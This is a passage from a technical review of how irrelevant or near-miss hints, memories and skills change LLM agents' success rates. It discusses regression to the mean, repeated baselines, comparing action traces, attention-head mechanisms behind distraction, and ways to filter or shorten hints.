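The first row fits badly, perhaps because in many real pairs that start level, both models start at four out of four and can only fall. The calculation shows that a tester should expect a result like 61 out of 64 if the records had no effect. It doesn't prove that they had no effect, and real tasks aren't all coin tosses.

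### Losses at the ceiling

The best way to measure regression to the mean is to repeat the baseline and see how far the ceiling group falls on its own. Medical researchers do this with placebos. *Many continuous variables should be analyzed using the relative scale* examines whether an asthma drug helps most in patients whose breathing worsens most after exercise. The estimated slope of benefit against severity was −0.69. In 45 patients who took a placebo twice, the slope between the two placebo tests was −0.15, so regression to the mean could explain only a small part of the drug's result.

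Fan and colleagues didn't repeat their baseline. The unrelated passage is the nearest substitute, since its content can't mislead an agent about a particular bug. An appendix to their study gives the net changes separately for tasks at the ceiling and below it. Added up over the three models, with the four memory systems averaged, they are:

| Added text | At the ceiling (560 runs) | Below the ceiling (772 runs) | Total |
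|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated passage | −44 | +23 | −21 |
| Retrieved record | −64 | +33 | −32 |
| Verified record | −51 | +82 | +31 |

At the ceiling, the agents lost 44 successes with the unrelated passage, which is about a cat and a library, and about 64 with a retrieved record. More than two thirds of the apparent damage from retrieved records therefore also appears with unrelated text. With the verified record, which is short and relevant, the agents lost 51 successes.

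The remaining difference of 20 successes, or 3.6% of the runs, could well be real, since the average retrieved record did worse than the passage at the ceiling for each of the three models. But runs of the same task aren't independent, and the study gives no interval for this difference. The 44 losses at the ceiling may also include some real harm from the passage. If the passage had no effect, gains below the ceiling would on average equal those losses, but there were only 23.

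On tasks below the ceiling, the verified records gained 82 successes and the unrelated passage gained 23. The verified records raised success by 3.9 points over the unrelated passage. Comparing the records with the passage gives stronger evidence that they help than comparing them with the baseline.

A tester can avoid this problem by running the baseline eight times, using four runs to sort the tasks and the other four for the comparison. In the invented benchmark, the ceiling group would then score about 170 both in the second set of baseline runs and with an inert hint, so the false loss would disappear.

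### How well headroom predicts the direction of change

The success count changed in 641 of the 1,332 combinations of task, model and memory system, which cover all three models and four systems. Fan and colleagues report that a rule using only the baseline count correctly predicted whether the count rose or fell in 56.5% of those 641 cases, and a rule using only the record's content did so in 52.4%.

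Neither figure is impressive. The numbers of gains and losses below follow from the published percentages:

| Baseline successes | Combinations | Gains | Losses | Average change in successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | 89 | 0 | +0.66 |
| 1 | 152 | 49 | 48 | +0.23 |
| 2 | 184 | 71 | 77 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 216 | 83 | 74 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 560 | 0 | 150 | −0.46 |

There are 349 losses in total, so a rule that always predicts a loss would be right 54.4% of the time. That is better than the rule based on content and only 2 points worse than the rule based on headroom.

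The 56.5% probably underestimates how accurately the baseline count can predict gains and losses. It matches the accuracy of a rule that predicts a gain when the count is 0 or 1, a loss when it is 3 or 4, and nothing when it is 2, with all 148 cases at 2 counted as wrong. Predicting a loss at 4 and a gain at every other count would be right in 69% of cases.

But that higher figure comes from cases where the task failed or passed every baseline run, so its result could change in only one direction. In the 402 cases where the task passed 1, 2 or 3 baseline runs and could change in either direction, predicting a gain after 1 pass and a loss after 2 or 3 is right 200 times, which is no better than chance.

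The same restriction weakens the study's advice on when to supply a record. When the model had failed all four baseline runs and the record shared at least a folder or an identifier with the verified record's source, success rose in 55.2% of 58 cases "with no observed loss". No loss could have been observed, because measured success was already zero. Supplying hints where the agent struggles is still sensible, since a task it never solves has no success to lose, but four failures in a row don't prove that the agent never solves a task.

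### Deleting lines from the records

Fan and colleagues also looked for what was wrong with the records. They took the 231 cases in which deepseek-v4-pro or kimi-k2.7-code did worse with a retrieved record than without, and used a script to assign each one a cause:

- In 160 cases, the system had found relevant history, but the record left out the fix or buried it in a long transcript.
- In 37, the relevant history had never entered the store.
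- In 31, the record was good and the agent still failed.
- In 3, the system had ranked the wrong record first.

Two other language models classified the same cases and often disagreed with the script about whether the ranking or the form of the record was to blame. A bigger problem is that the script assigned a cause to every case and had no category for chance, although some of the 231 tasks would have done worse in a rerun even without a record.

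In 64 of the cases, the main flaw was that the record contained lines that looked like instructions, which might have led the agent to follow an old task. The researchers tested this on 62 of them, with four new runs for each edited version:

| Version of the record | Average successes out of four |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 1.37 |
| Instruction-like lines deleted | 1.97 |
| The same number of other lines deleted at random | 1.85 |

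Deleting random lines helped about as much as deleting the instructions, so the instructions don't seem to be the main problem. The comparison is fair because both edited versions had new runs. The two improvements are 0.54 and 0.52 without the eight cases where deleting the instructions left the record empty.

Fan and colleagues didn't rerun the untouched records, so their conclusion that the sheer volume of text does the harm doesn't follow. The 1.37 comes from the original runs, which they had selected for going badly, so new runs with the same untouched records would probably have scored higher too. In the coin-toss example, cases selected for doing worse with the record average 1.25 successes, then 2.0 in their next four runs with nothing deleted. That increase of 0.75 is larger than either improvement in the table. Fan and colleagues could have settled the question by running the untouched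 record again as a fourth version.

### Studies that repeat the baseline

*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) supplies the missing control. A coding agent running on gpt-6-luna, an OpenAI model, attempted each of 500 software repairs four times with no memory and four times with each of four memory set-ups. On average, 71.5% to 98.6% of the items in a delivery were irrelevant, depending on the memory system.

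When the agent ran twice without memory, each run solved an average of 18.1 tasks that the other failed. Compared with a run without memory, a run with a mostly irrelevant memory gained 17.3 to 20.4 tasks and lost 15.3 to 21.4, depending on the set-up. The agent therefore gained and lost about as many tasks with the memory as it did when rerun without it.

Average success barely changed either, at 73.0% without memory and between 72.7% and 73.4% with it. No confidence interval extended below −1.6 points, so all four set-ups would pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. This is some of the strongest evidence that an agent can ignore irrelevant hints on average. However, one of the memory systems nearly quadrupled the cost per task.

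Regression to the mean was much smaller than in VibeMemBench among the 328 of 500 tasks that the agent solved in all four baseline runs. With memory, the agent failed only 1.7% of its later runs on these tasks, compared with net losses of 7.9% for the unrelated passage in VibeMemBench. Task selection probably explains much of the difference. Fan and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference model failed at least once and on which its results improved, so they would have kept many tasks with uncertain outcomes.

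*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used a control even closer to the real intervention in a robot experiment. The control changed one number in the robot's memory by the smallest amount the computer can represent, and 11.9% of outcomes changed. Swapping in a memory of a different fact changed 14.2%. Without the control, the swap would seem to affect about one task in seven.

Many studies of individual outcomes have no such control. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) compared agents with and without skills on office tasks, with one run per condition. It counted 553 gains and 324 losses (7.4% of comparisons), and attributes the losses to the added skills. If 10% to 25% of outcomes flip on a plain rerun, losses would make up 5% to 12.5% of comparisons, so chance could account for all of them. The surplus of gains is harder to explain by chance, especially for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gained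 59 to 66 spreadsheet tasks with each set of skills and lost 16 to 20.

### Confirming which tasks are affected

Apparent gains can disappear when a run is repeated. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) tested whether reminding a small coding agent of its last finding helps it solve tasks. In the first 48 tasks, the agent solved five only with the reminder and one only without it. Renor then ran the agent without the reminder a second time, and it solved all five. On 50 further tasks, the agent solved one only with the reminder and six only without it.

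To identify the affected tasks, a tester should therefore use the first set of runs to find candidates, then run those candidates again in both conditions. Only the new runs should count as evidence, because the candidates were chosen based on the old ones. Four new runs per condition are rarely enough, since even four successes in one condition and four failures in the other give a p-value of 0.029. With ten runs per condition, a drop from ten successes to five has a p-value of 0.033, and if there are many candidates, a few will reach that level by chance.

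Checking 20 candidates this way takes 400 runs, slightly fewer than one complete VibeMemBench condition for a single model. The check will find tasks that a hint causes the agent to fail nearly every time, as the A-MEM record apparently did with aiohttp-7907, but it will usually miss a task whose chance of success falls from 90% to 75%.

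## Tracing the cause of a changed outcome

Repeated runs can confirm that a hint makes an agent fail a task, but they don't show what the agent did differently. To find that out, a tester has to read the record of which pages the agent opened, which commands it ran and which files it wrote. This takes far longer than counting passes, so it makes sense only for tasks where fresh runs have confirmed the effect. Otherwise the tester will end up explaining differences that came from chance.

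### Comparing two action records

Take the exchange-rate question again, and suppose that the agent usually passes without a hint and usually fails with the European Central Bank (ECB) procedure. These are two invented records:

| Step | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "Bank of England dollar rate" | Search for "official pound dollar rate" |
| 2 | Open the Bank of England's rates page | Open the ECB's reference rates page |
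| 3 | Select the US dollar | Open the US dollar page |
| 4 | Enter the date | Enter the date at both ends of the range |
| 5 | Read the rate | Switch from the chart to the table |
| 6 | | Read the rate |

The records already differ at step 1, but either search could have led to the right page. The difference that changed the outcome comes at step 2.

To line up longer records, the tester reduces each action to its type and target, such as "open" and "Bank of England rates page", which removes differences in wording. A program can then compare the two lists as it would two versions of a document, by finding the longest series of actions that appears in both in the same order. The remaining actions are those that only one run took.

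Comparing a single pair of runs can still be misleading, because runs of the same task diverge early even when nothing has changed. The first difference between two runs is therefore usually uninformative. It is better to compare several runs from each condition and look for the earliest action that most of the failed runs with the hint share and the successful baseline runs lack.

In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) compare a failed run in which a coding agent had a skill with a successful run of the same task. They check whether the agent changed the installed software in the failed run, and whether the skill included instructions to do so. They also check whether the agent wrote its files in the required location, whether it produced the required file, and whether any required part of that file is wrong or missing.

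### Deciding whether the hint caused the difference

Suppose the agent opens the ECB's page in 8 of 10 runs with the procedure and in none of 10 baseline runs. Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions from small samples, gives p = 0.0007. If 3 of the 10 runs with the procedure pass, compared with 7 of the 10 baseline runs, the same test gives p = 0.18. Linking a hint to an action the agent almost never takes by itself is much easier than linking it to a failure, because agents fail for many reasons.

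The tester can then look for details in the action that the agent could only have got from the hint, such as an unusual file name. Changing a detail in the retrieved text is a stronger test. If the tester edits the procedure to require the rate to three decimal places instead of four, and the agent's answers change to match, the agent is following the procedure.

Even if the hint caused the action, the action may not have caused the failure. An agent can open the wrong site, notice, and go back, although Quan and Liu saw skills keep agents on a wrong page. To find out, the tester can copy the run just before the differing action and continue each copy several times, with the hint in some copies and without it in others. Luo and colleagues tested swapped notes this way. The tester can also leave the hint in place and force the correct action. If the agent then passes, opening the wrong site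 caused the failure. If it still fails, the cause is something later in the run.

Most published explanations of changed outcomes haven't been tested this way. In the aiohttp case, for example, nobody reran the agent with a different file name in the retrieved record.

### Extra checking

In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, Liu (2026) found that irrelevant text can make an agent look things up more often. The agent had 24 turns to complete ten tasks in a simulated project. Three of its tools looked up information about tasks and resources, and a fourth carried out a task. At turn 10, Liu shortened the agent's prompt. In one condition, the shortened prompt held only the most recent turns. In another, it held a digest of facts the agent had already found, followed by as many recent turns as would fit. In a third, most of the digest described tasks and resources that did not exist.

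An agent running on deepseek-v4-flash made 20.4 lookups per run when its digest held real facts and 31.9 when it held invented ones. That is 57% more, and the number rose in all 20 pairs of runs. But this comparison both removes the real facts and adds invented ones. With no digest, the agent made about 27 lookups, so the invented facts raised the number by 18%, and the loss of the real facts accounts for the rest. Some of that 18% may come from the digest taking up room that would otherwise have held recent turns.

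The agent completed 81% of the tasks with the invented facts and 75% with the real ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), so a tester who recorded only completed tasks would have seen no harm. The agent could make several lookups in one turn, so the extra lookups didn't have to displace any work.

Liu stored only call totals, so it isn't clear whether the agent was looking up the invented tasks or rechecking the real ones. The effect disappeared when the digest was shorter, and GPT-5.5 made slightly fewer lookups with the invented facts than with no digest (27.4 versus 29.6).

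Skills can cause extra checking more directly, when their instructions call for it. Dong and colleagues collected 182 cases in which an agent passed with a skill but used more than twice the tokens or time of another successful run. In 67 of these, the main cause of the extra usage was repeated testing, rebuilding or working through a checklist after the agent had produced the required result.

### Dropped checks

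A hint can also stop an agent from checking. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, gave agents a database and asked for six facts from it. An easier version gave one column a clearer name and added two hints, one to start by looking up the database's structure and one to remember that zero can be a correct answer.

Averaged over all the models, the changes helped a little, but they hurt the strongest model in the study, Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507. On two types of hardware, it succeeded in 335 of 480 attempts (70%) at the original version and 276 of 480 (58%) at the version with hints. An earlier release of the same model improved from 46% to 55%.

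Roig read the failed attempts and found two changes. With the hints, the model more often capitalized search terms that it had mostly copied exactly from the task without the hints. For example, it wrote "Active" instead of "active", apparently because it expected databases to capitalize such values. These errors rose by 13 to 16%. With the hints, the model also never looked at some real values in the database before relying on a guess, which it had done in 15 of 480 attempts without the hints. Of those 15 attempts, 14 succeeded.

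This check is very unlikely to have disappeared by chance, but of the 59 successes the model lost overall, at most 14 could have depended on looking at real values. Capitalization seems to be the larger cause. Because Roig changed the column name and added the hints at the same time, the experiment can't show which change was responsible. The hints were also written for this task, so the result is evidence that well-meant advice can suppress a check, but only indirect evidence about irrelevant hints.

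The calendar experiment in the first section is a much stronger case, because there the agents' failure to check the documentation let outdated field names through.

### Wrong choices after loading a skill

Dong and colleagues looked for the reasons behind failed tasks in two benchmarks of agent skills. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6. For each task, the researchers added up to five public skills with similar descriptions to the benchmark's own, and the agent could decide whether to load the skill it had. They collected 125 failures that they attribute to skills:

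- In 86 cases, the agent built the required thing incorrectly or incompletely. It got a required element wrong in 46, left one out in 36, and got bogged down in the skill's procedure in 4.
- In 24, it put its work in the wrong place.
- In 13, the skill led to a software environment that didn't match the one used for the final check.
- In 2, the skill's description gave a misleading idea of where it applied.

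Obviously irrelevant skills caused very few of these failures. The usual problem was a skill on the right subject whose details didn't match the task. But the study's design made this result likely, since the researchers kept only skills with similar descriptions and let the agent decline to load them.

One task required a program that answers questions from retrieved documents, with settings for both the search and the language model. The skill's example had settings only for the search, and the agent left out the setting for the model. In another task, the agent had to add a file to an old version of openpyxl, a spreadsheet library. It installed a newer version elsewhere and tested its work there, but the final check used the old version.

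These examples differ in how well they support the claim that the skill was at fault. In the first, the agent's program has the same gap as the skill's example, which is a specific link between the two. In a third case, the agent had to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP and forgot to multiply by 100. Dong and colleagues blame the skill because a run with a different setup got it right, but they describe nothing in the skill that would lead to the mistake. Each setup was run only once, so the mistake could easily be an ordinary slip.

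Only 38 of the 125 failures come from comparisons with a run that had no skill. In the other 87, the agent failed with one skill and passed with another, so the second skill may have supplied help that the agent needed. When a failure appeared in both kinds of comparison, the researchers kept the comparison with the no-skill run, so the agent presumably also failed without a skill in most of the 87 cases.

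The causes differ between the two groups. These counts follow from the results the researchers give for an automatic labelling tool:

| Cause | Compared with no skill | Compared with another skill | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect or incomplete work | 17 | 69 | 86 |
| Wrong place, environment or scope | 21 | 18 | 39 |
| Total | 38 | 87 | 125 |

Incorrect or incomplete work makes up 69% of all the failures but only 45% of failures on tasks the agent had passed without a skill. For a tester who wants to know what a skill breaks, misplaced files and mismatched software deserve more attention than the overall counts suggest.

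The labelling tool, which runs on GPT-5.5, chose the same detailed cause as the researchers in 111 of the 125 cases. It can sort failures quickly, but it treats them as caused by the skill, so it would probably attribute a chance failure to the skill too.

### Copying from unrelated text

Sometimes the agent repeats something from the added text. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, 55 problems from two mathematics competitions. Its accuracy fell from 0.291 when it solved them from scratch to 0.127 when the prompt included four solutions to other problems. Of the 192 wrong outputs it gave with those solutions in the prompt, 104 matched an answer to one of the other problems.

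Coincidence probably explains few of the matches. In one of the competitions, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that solved a problem incorrectly would rarely give one of four unrelated answers by chance.

The prompt falsely presented the solutions as attempts at the problem and listed their final answers, which probably encouraged copying. Developers make a similar false claim if they introduce retrieved hints as "relevant experience" whenever the retriever returns something irrelevant.

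Wrong solutions to the same problem lowered accuracy about as much, to 0.173. In the main experiment, the model wrote about 1,700 tokens on average when it had such solutions and 8,300 when it had none. It seems to have done much less of its own work with them, which would lower accuracy even if it copied nothing.

In a further experiment, Farmanfarmaian tested for copying by taking wrong solutions to the same problem, keeping their reasoning, and replacing the final answer listed for each with a different wrong one. The model gave one of the new answers 6.8 percentage points more often than when the original answers were shown (95% interval 2.3 to 11.8). This is good evidence that the listed answers influence the output. Hiding the listed answers did not raise accuracy, but nearly all the solutions still mentioned their answers elsewhere, so it is unclear from this test how much of the loss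 comes from copying.

### Logits and attention heads

Action records show what the agent did with a hint. Researchers examine the calculations inside the model to see how a hint affects the words it chooses.

Logits are the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit rises by 1 and the others stay the same, the ratio of its probability to each of theirs grows by a factor of about 2.7.

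The model calculates the logits in a series of layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and every layer updates all the lists. Each layer contains several attention heads. At each position, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to that position and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of information from them to the position's list. The list at the last position determines the next token. Only attention heads move information between positions, so any effect of a hint on the next token has to pass through them. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model used in both of the following studies, has 1,024 heads.

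Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that a language model becomes more likely to produce a word next if the word is in the prompt, even if it has nothing to do with the question. They call this contextual entrainment. In one example, the model has to complete a sentence about the colour of mangoes, and putting the word "Promotion" before the sentence raises that word's logit. The effect appeared in all five models they tested, on many kinds of facts.

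A word from the irrelevant context usually starts with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and appearing in the prompt can multiply that by 10 to 100. Even after this increase, called entrainment, most of these words remain far less likely than the right answer. Entrainment should therefore matter most when no answer has a high probability to begin with, or when the added word is a plausible answer.

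The size of the increase depends on the meaning of the context. Before a question about which continent Greece is in, the false statement that Japan is in Africa raises "Africa" more than the true statement that Japan is in Asia raises "Asia". Related text can also improve the answer. Given only the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured words like "love" and "football", but it favoured "Spanish" after a sentence saying that Russia's primary language is Russian.

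Niu and colleagues also identified the attention heads that produce the effect, which are 3 to 10% of the total. Switching them off greatly reduced entrainment and made the model's output similar to its output without the added text. Entrainment could explain why the small mathematics model repeated unrelated answers, but Farmanfarmaian did not examine that model's internals.

### The Intrusion Pathway

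Entrainment makes words from the prompt more likely, but it doesn't explain why the right answer's own logit falls. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Intrusion Pathway*, using the sentence "The capital of Germany is". They measured how the logit of "Berlin" changed when they put different texts in front of it:

| Added text | Change in Berlin's logit |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
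| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

A sentence about computers lowers the logit for "Berlin" almost as much as a false statement about Germany's capital does. The sentence about France raises the logit, perhaps because it shows what kind of answer should follow.

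These figures make the harm look larger than it usually is. A drop in Berlin's logit matters only if the logits of competing words don't drop as well. Over a whole set of facts, short irrelevant texts lowered the right answer's logit in Llama-3.1-8B by 1.45 on average but reduced its lead over the strongest competitor by only 0.28. Paragraphs of about 100 tokens did more harm, lowering the logit by 1.88 and the lead by 1.20. In Qwen2.5-7B, the short texts raised the right answer's logit.

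The researchers then followed the information through the model:

1. Early in the calculation, the model adds related information at each word. At "Germany", this includes facts about Germany, and the irrelevant sentence hardly changes them. At "Computers", the model adds information about computers.
2. Some heads copy words from the irrelevant sentence to the last position, where the model chooses the next token.
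3. Other heads find words that fit the question, such as the name of a city. These heads mostly ignore the irrelevant sentence, giving it about 1% of their attention.
4. The right answer loses support anyway, so the damage must come from somewhere else.

To find where in the model irrelevant text has its effect, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the output of the middle-layer attention heads at the last position with their output from a run without that text. In four of the five models, this restored 41 to 90% of the lost logit. But when the added text was useful, the same replacement removed 45 to 87% of its benefit. They therefore needed to find a smaller set of heads that carry information from irrelevant text but not from useful text.

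### How the researchers score intrusion heads

For each head, they measured two things: a, the share of its attention that goes from the last position to the irrelevant text, and d, how much the head directly adds to the right answer's logit. They compared d without the text (d₀) and with it (d₁), and averaged over N examples:

score = (1/N) × Σ a × max(0, d₀ − d₁)

Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to the sentence about computers, and its contribution to Berlin's logit falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Its score for that example is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If it gave the sentence only 5% of its attention and its contribution fell by the same amount, it would score 0.015. If the contribution rises, the score is zero. The researchers call the heads with the highest average scores intrusion heads.

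What these heads read from the irrelevant sentence, including "Computers", raises related words but has almost no direct effect on Berlin. Berlin loses support because the heads' contributions from the rest of the prompt become weaker. Lost attention doesn't fully explain this weakening. In Llama-3.1-8B, the irrelevant text took about 9% of the heads' attention, but nearly all of that would otherwise have gone to the start-of-text marker, which carries little information about Germany.

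Intrusion and entrainment also seem to involve different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads include none of the 36 published entrainment heads. Sets this small would often have no overlap by chance, but 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

### Masking about ten heads

Kukreja and colleagues then chose about ten intrusion heads in each of four models, leaving out heads important for using helpful text. At the last position, they blocked these heads from reading the added context. The blocked attention goes to the remaining positions. If a head had given 40% of its attention to the context, its weights on everything else grow by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

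They selected the heads on simple facts and then tested the same heads on four other tasks. Masking them recovered, on average, 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text. A separate calculation in their appendix gives 45% instead of 63% for one task, PubMedQA, which would lower the average to 52%.

The average covers very uneven results. In these examples, GSM-IC is the set of school problems by Shi and colleagues, HotpotQA has questions about Wikipedia passages, and PubMedQA has questions about medical abstracts:

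| Task and model | No irrelevant text | Irrelevant text | Heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-IC, Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 47% | 59% |
| GSM-IC, Mistral-7B | 66% | 38% | 51% |
| HotpotQA with four added passages, Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 44% | 44% |
| HotpotQA with eight added passages, Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 18% | 47% |
| PubMedQA with two added abstracts, Mistral-7B | 86% | 58% | 58% |
| PubMedQA with four added abstracts, Mistral-7B | 86% | 58% | 79% |

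Masking can make a large difference, but it is less clear whether it works for the reason the Berlin example suggests. In tests on simple facts, masking a related set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B made the right answer slightly less likely after long irrelevant texts. Yet in the same model, masking recovered 71% of the loss on GSM-IC. The tests on the four tasks also lack a comparison with masking ten randomly chosen heads, which would show how much of the improvement is specific to intrusion heads.

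The study's most striking figure, a 97.6% recovery, comes from a different experiment. For every token, the researchers replaced the model's entire list of numbers at the last position with the list from a run without irrelevant text. They did this with only two layers left, when the model was already close to its final answer. Replacing the list that late almost guarantees a high recovery, so the result is weak evidence of where the damage began.

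### From small models to agents

The main results come from base models with about seven or eight billion parameters. These models were trained to continue text, but not to follow instructions or use tools. Most measurements concern only the next token after a sentence or short paragraph. An agent, by contrast, may read tens of thousands of tokens over dozens of steps, reason before each action, and check a hint against what it finds.

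The available comparisons suggest that the details differ in instruction-trained models. Niu and colleagues found that irrelevant text lowers the right answer's logit in four of the five models they tested, and the exception was the instruction-trained one. When Kukreja and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-trained version, only six of the ten heads they would have masked were the same in both.

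It is plausible that an ECB procedure, while it stays in the prompt, makes the name and address of the ECB's site more likely at every step, and that this sometimes leads the agent to the wrong page. But this is an inference from much simpler tests, and none of these studies traced an agent's action to particular heads. Researchers could check it by taking an agent that runs on an open model, finding a step where a hint reliably changes its action, and masking the intrusion heads at that step.

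## Reducing the harm from unhelpful hints

Masking attention heads requires access to a model's internals, which most developers don't have. But they control what goes into the prompt, so the first measure to try is keeping unhelpful hints out of it.

### Withholding hints that don't fit

A match check compares a hint with the task before the hint enters the prompt. For the exchange-rate question, it could look at three things:

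| | The task | The European Central Bank (ECB) procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Bank of England | ECB |
| Type of data | Dollars per pound on one date | Units of a currency per euro on one date |
| Required source | A Bank of England page | An ECB page |

The procedure's text alone shows that it fails on all three. But the retriever in the EconSkills experiment ranked skills only by name and purpose, so the preconditions did not affect which skills the agent received.

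Some newer systems do make such checks. In *Learning by Doing*, the agent can restrict its search to a kind of task, a set of tools or an environment. It then reads short descriptions of the skills and opens only those it picks. *SkillBrowser* returns nothing if every skill requires an input that the task doesn't provide, if no candidate has the required capability, or if every candidate scores below a threshold. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) notifies the agent when it has found no relevant skill, and the agent must acknowledge this before continuing.

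Quan and Liu's results allow a rough estimate of what a match check that made no errors could achieve. Their agent solved 93 of 360 tasks with one optional hint on every task, and 101 with no hints. If a check had passed only the hints for the 150 tasks with a fitting skill, the agent would have solved about 69 of those tasks and 35 of the other 210, or 104 in total. The check would remove the harm from near misses, but it wouldn't make the fitting hints more useful.

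### Choosing a threshold

Real checks make mistakes. A stricter threshold blocks more near misses, but it also blocks more hints that would have helped.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 tasks. A fitting hint raises its chance of success by 8 percentage points and a near miss lowers it by 5, roughly as in EconSkills. The shares of hints that pass each threshold are invented. The last two columns show the change in the number of solved tasks when the store has a fitting hint for 400 of the tasks, and when it has one for only 100:

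| Threshold | Fitting hints passed | Near misses passed | 400 fitting hints | 100 fitting hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | +2 | −37 |
| Low | 95% | 50% | +15 | −15 |
| Medium | 80% | 15% | +21 | 0 |
| High | 40% | 2% | +12 | +2 |
| Return nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With 400 fitting hints, moving from the low threshold to the medium one blocks 60 fitting hints, which loses 4.8 successes, and 210 near misses, which gains 10.5. Moving from medium to high loses 12.8 successes and gains only 3.9. A stricter threshold is worthwhile if it blocks more than 8/5 = 1.6 near misses for every fitting hint it blocks.

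With only 100 fitting hints, the high threshold is the best of the five, although it gains almost nothing. The right threshold therefore depends on how well the store covers the agent's tasks, so developers can't simply copy one from another system.

### Learning from past results

Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, base the decision on what a skill has done before instead of on what it says. For each of 20 skills, they ran 12 tasks both with and without the skill. When a new task arrives, their program finds the five most similar of these tasks and calculates

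score = (0.5 + Σ wⱼyⱼ) / (1 + Σ wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the similarity of past task j to the new one, and yⱼ is 1 if the skill turned a failure into a success, 0 if it did the reverse, and ½ if it made no difference. The agent gets the skill if the score is above 0.5.

For example, suppose the skill helped on a task with similarity 0.6, hurt on one with similarity 0.2, and made no difference on three with similarities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The score is (0.5 + 1.2) / (1 + 2.0) = 0.57, so the agent gets the skill. The agent gets the skill only if the tasks it helped have a higher total similarity to the new task than the tasks it hurt, so tasks where it made no difference never change the decision. With no past results, the agent does not get the skill.

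On 160 new tasks, the model solved 81.9% with no skills and 91.3% using this rule to choose when to load a skill. Having a language model judge whether to load each skill gave the same 91.3%, but it loaded the skill on 98.8% of tasks, compared with 26.3% under the rule. The rule kept most of the skills out of the prompt, but this didn't raise the success rate above that of the language model's judgment.

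The past results help explain why. In them, the model solved 204 of 240 tasks both with and without the skill, solved 23 only with it and 7 only without it, and failed 6 either way. Compared with always loading the skill, a perfect check could add only 7 successes, while a bad one could lose 23. The tasks were logic puzzles and medical calculations, and the skills generally suited them. A check could add more successes if the store returned many near misses.

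An agent's ordinary logs can also mislead developers about how much a skill helps, because they record only runs with the skill. Here, they would show 227 successes, but not that the model also achieved 204 of them without the skill. When Guo and colleagues gave their rule this kind of record, it loaded skills in almost every case.

### Passing on less text

A developer can also shorten a hint that passes the check, though the evidence that this reduces harm is inconclusive. In EconSkills, the raw record of a successful run was far more harmful than a skill on the same subject, but the comparison didn't isolate the effect of length. VibeMemBench tested deleting lines from records but didn't rerun the untouched records for comparison.

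The method of shortening matters a great deal. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents on simulated customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In the hardest tasks, the agent learned a fact in one session, such as an agreed refund, received a correction in a later one, and then had to act on the latest value. These are the success rates with gpt-4.1-mini, averaged over three runs of the test:

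| What the agent received | Customer support | IT operations | Personal assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved records of earlier sessions | 70% | 38% | 37% |
| A summary that a model rewrote after each session | 98% | 80% | 100% |

When a fact changes, a model that rewrites its summary after each session tends to drop the old value, which keeps it out of the prompt. Retrieval can return both the old and new values without indicating which is current.

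But with a first version of the summary, which cut off the text at a fixed length, the success rates on these tasks were 0%, 15% and 0%. In another part of the study, Mishra and Mishra replaced hand-written rules for extracting facts with a language model. Success on IT tasks that needed several facts fell from 100% to 40%, because the model missed facts that the rules had found.

Lee and colleagues had similar results when they tested three published methods that use a language model to refine or reorganise the context. None noticeably improved results on NoisyBench. The methods removed only some of the irrelevant text and sometimes removed information the task needed, and irrelevant text could also mislead the language models they relied on.

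### Permission to ignore the hint

Adding a sentence telling the agent it may ignore a hint takes almost no effort. This raised accuracy slightly in the school-mathematics experiment, but it didn't prevent the loss from near-miss hints in EconSkills.

*Fine-Tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills* (Ibrahim, Rozanov and Rei, 2025) tested retrieved hints that came with an instruction to prefer the current observation if it conflicted with a hint. On simulated household tasks, three short hints raised the success rate of a seven-billion-parameter model from 26.5% to 71.3%. In an online shop, the same model's success rate fell from 13.0% to 8.5%, and its average score for matching the purchase to the request fell from 28 to 18. The hints pushed it towards the wrong product attributes or made its searches too narrow. A model twice the size improved in both settings. The shop results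 cover only 100 tasks for each of two agent designs, so the drop in success amounts to nine runs, but the instruction clearly didn't make the hints safe for the smaller model.

Prompting gave mixed results in NoisyBench. Lee and colleagues tried a prompt on three models with each of three kinds of irrelevant text, and the average score rose in five of the nine combinations and fell in four. It rose for all three models with look-alike text and fell for all three with random chats. The largest improvement was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with look-alike text, where the published average, a harmonic mean, went from 6.3 to 14.4. But nearly all of that rise comes from the score for retail customer service, which went from 0.8 to 3.5.

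This prompt was a method for helping models find information in a large collection of text, not just permission to ignore irrelevant text. NoisyBench's conclusion that prompting fails therefore overstates its evidence against such permission. Together, the studies justify including a sentence that gives this permission, but not relying on it.

### Training on a mixture of good and bad passages

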